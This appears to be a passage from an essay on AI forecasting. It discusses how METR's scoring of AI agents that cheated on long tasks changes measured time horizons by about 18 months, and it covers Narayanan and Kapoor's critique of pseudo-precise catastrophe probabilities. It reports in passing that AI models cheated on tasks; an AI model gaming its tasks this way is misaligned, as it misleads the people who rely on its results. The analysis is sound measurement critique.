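Better measurement could narrow the intervals, but it would not determine which row to use. A company that wants honest work should count cheating as failure. This may understate the AI's ability, since it might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

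If horizons double every four months, the gap between the first and last rows amounts to

log₂(270 ÷ 11.3) ≈ 4.6 doublings,

or about 18 months of progress. A forecaster who fed one of these figures into the simple model above could therefore move the arrival of an automated coder by a year and a half just by changing how he scored cheating. Kokotajlo's median moved by about as much in the spring.

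METR said that it considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its report shows the role of judgment about as clearly as a technical report can, because a reader who finds one number immediately sees the other two and the rule behind each. eWeek also conveyed the caveat when it covered the test a month later, with a headline about the scoring rules that did not present any of the three figures as the result.

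### What happens when the number travels alone

The 2022 tournament's organisers published the forecasters' reasons at length, so Narayanan and Kapoor could judge how good they were. They found the same sort of speculation that anyone might offer, for example that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident. They rejected the tournament's numbers but praised its transparency, and they thought policymakers should ignore surveys that report only researchers' combined estimates. Publishing the reasons alongside a median of 3 per cent shows that the figure is a judgment, which is hidden when the figure appears alone on a ministry slide.

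Narayanan and Kapoor argued that experts turn "vague intuitions" into "pseudo-precise numbers", which policymakers then turn back into vague intuitions of their own. Their example was Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission. She called herself an optimist about technology because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent.

Critics of systems analysis feared that numbers would intimidate readers, but the experiments on numerical credibility gave little reason to expect this. Khan was not intimidated and took comfort from her figure, although Narayanan and Kapoor considered it about a thousand times too high for an optimist.
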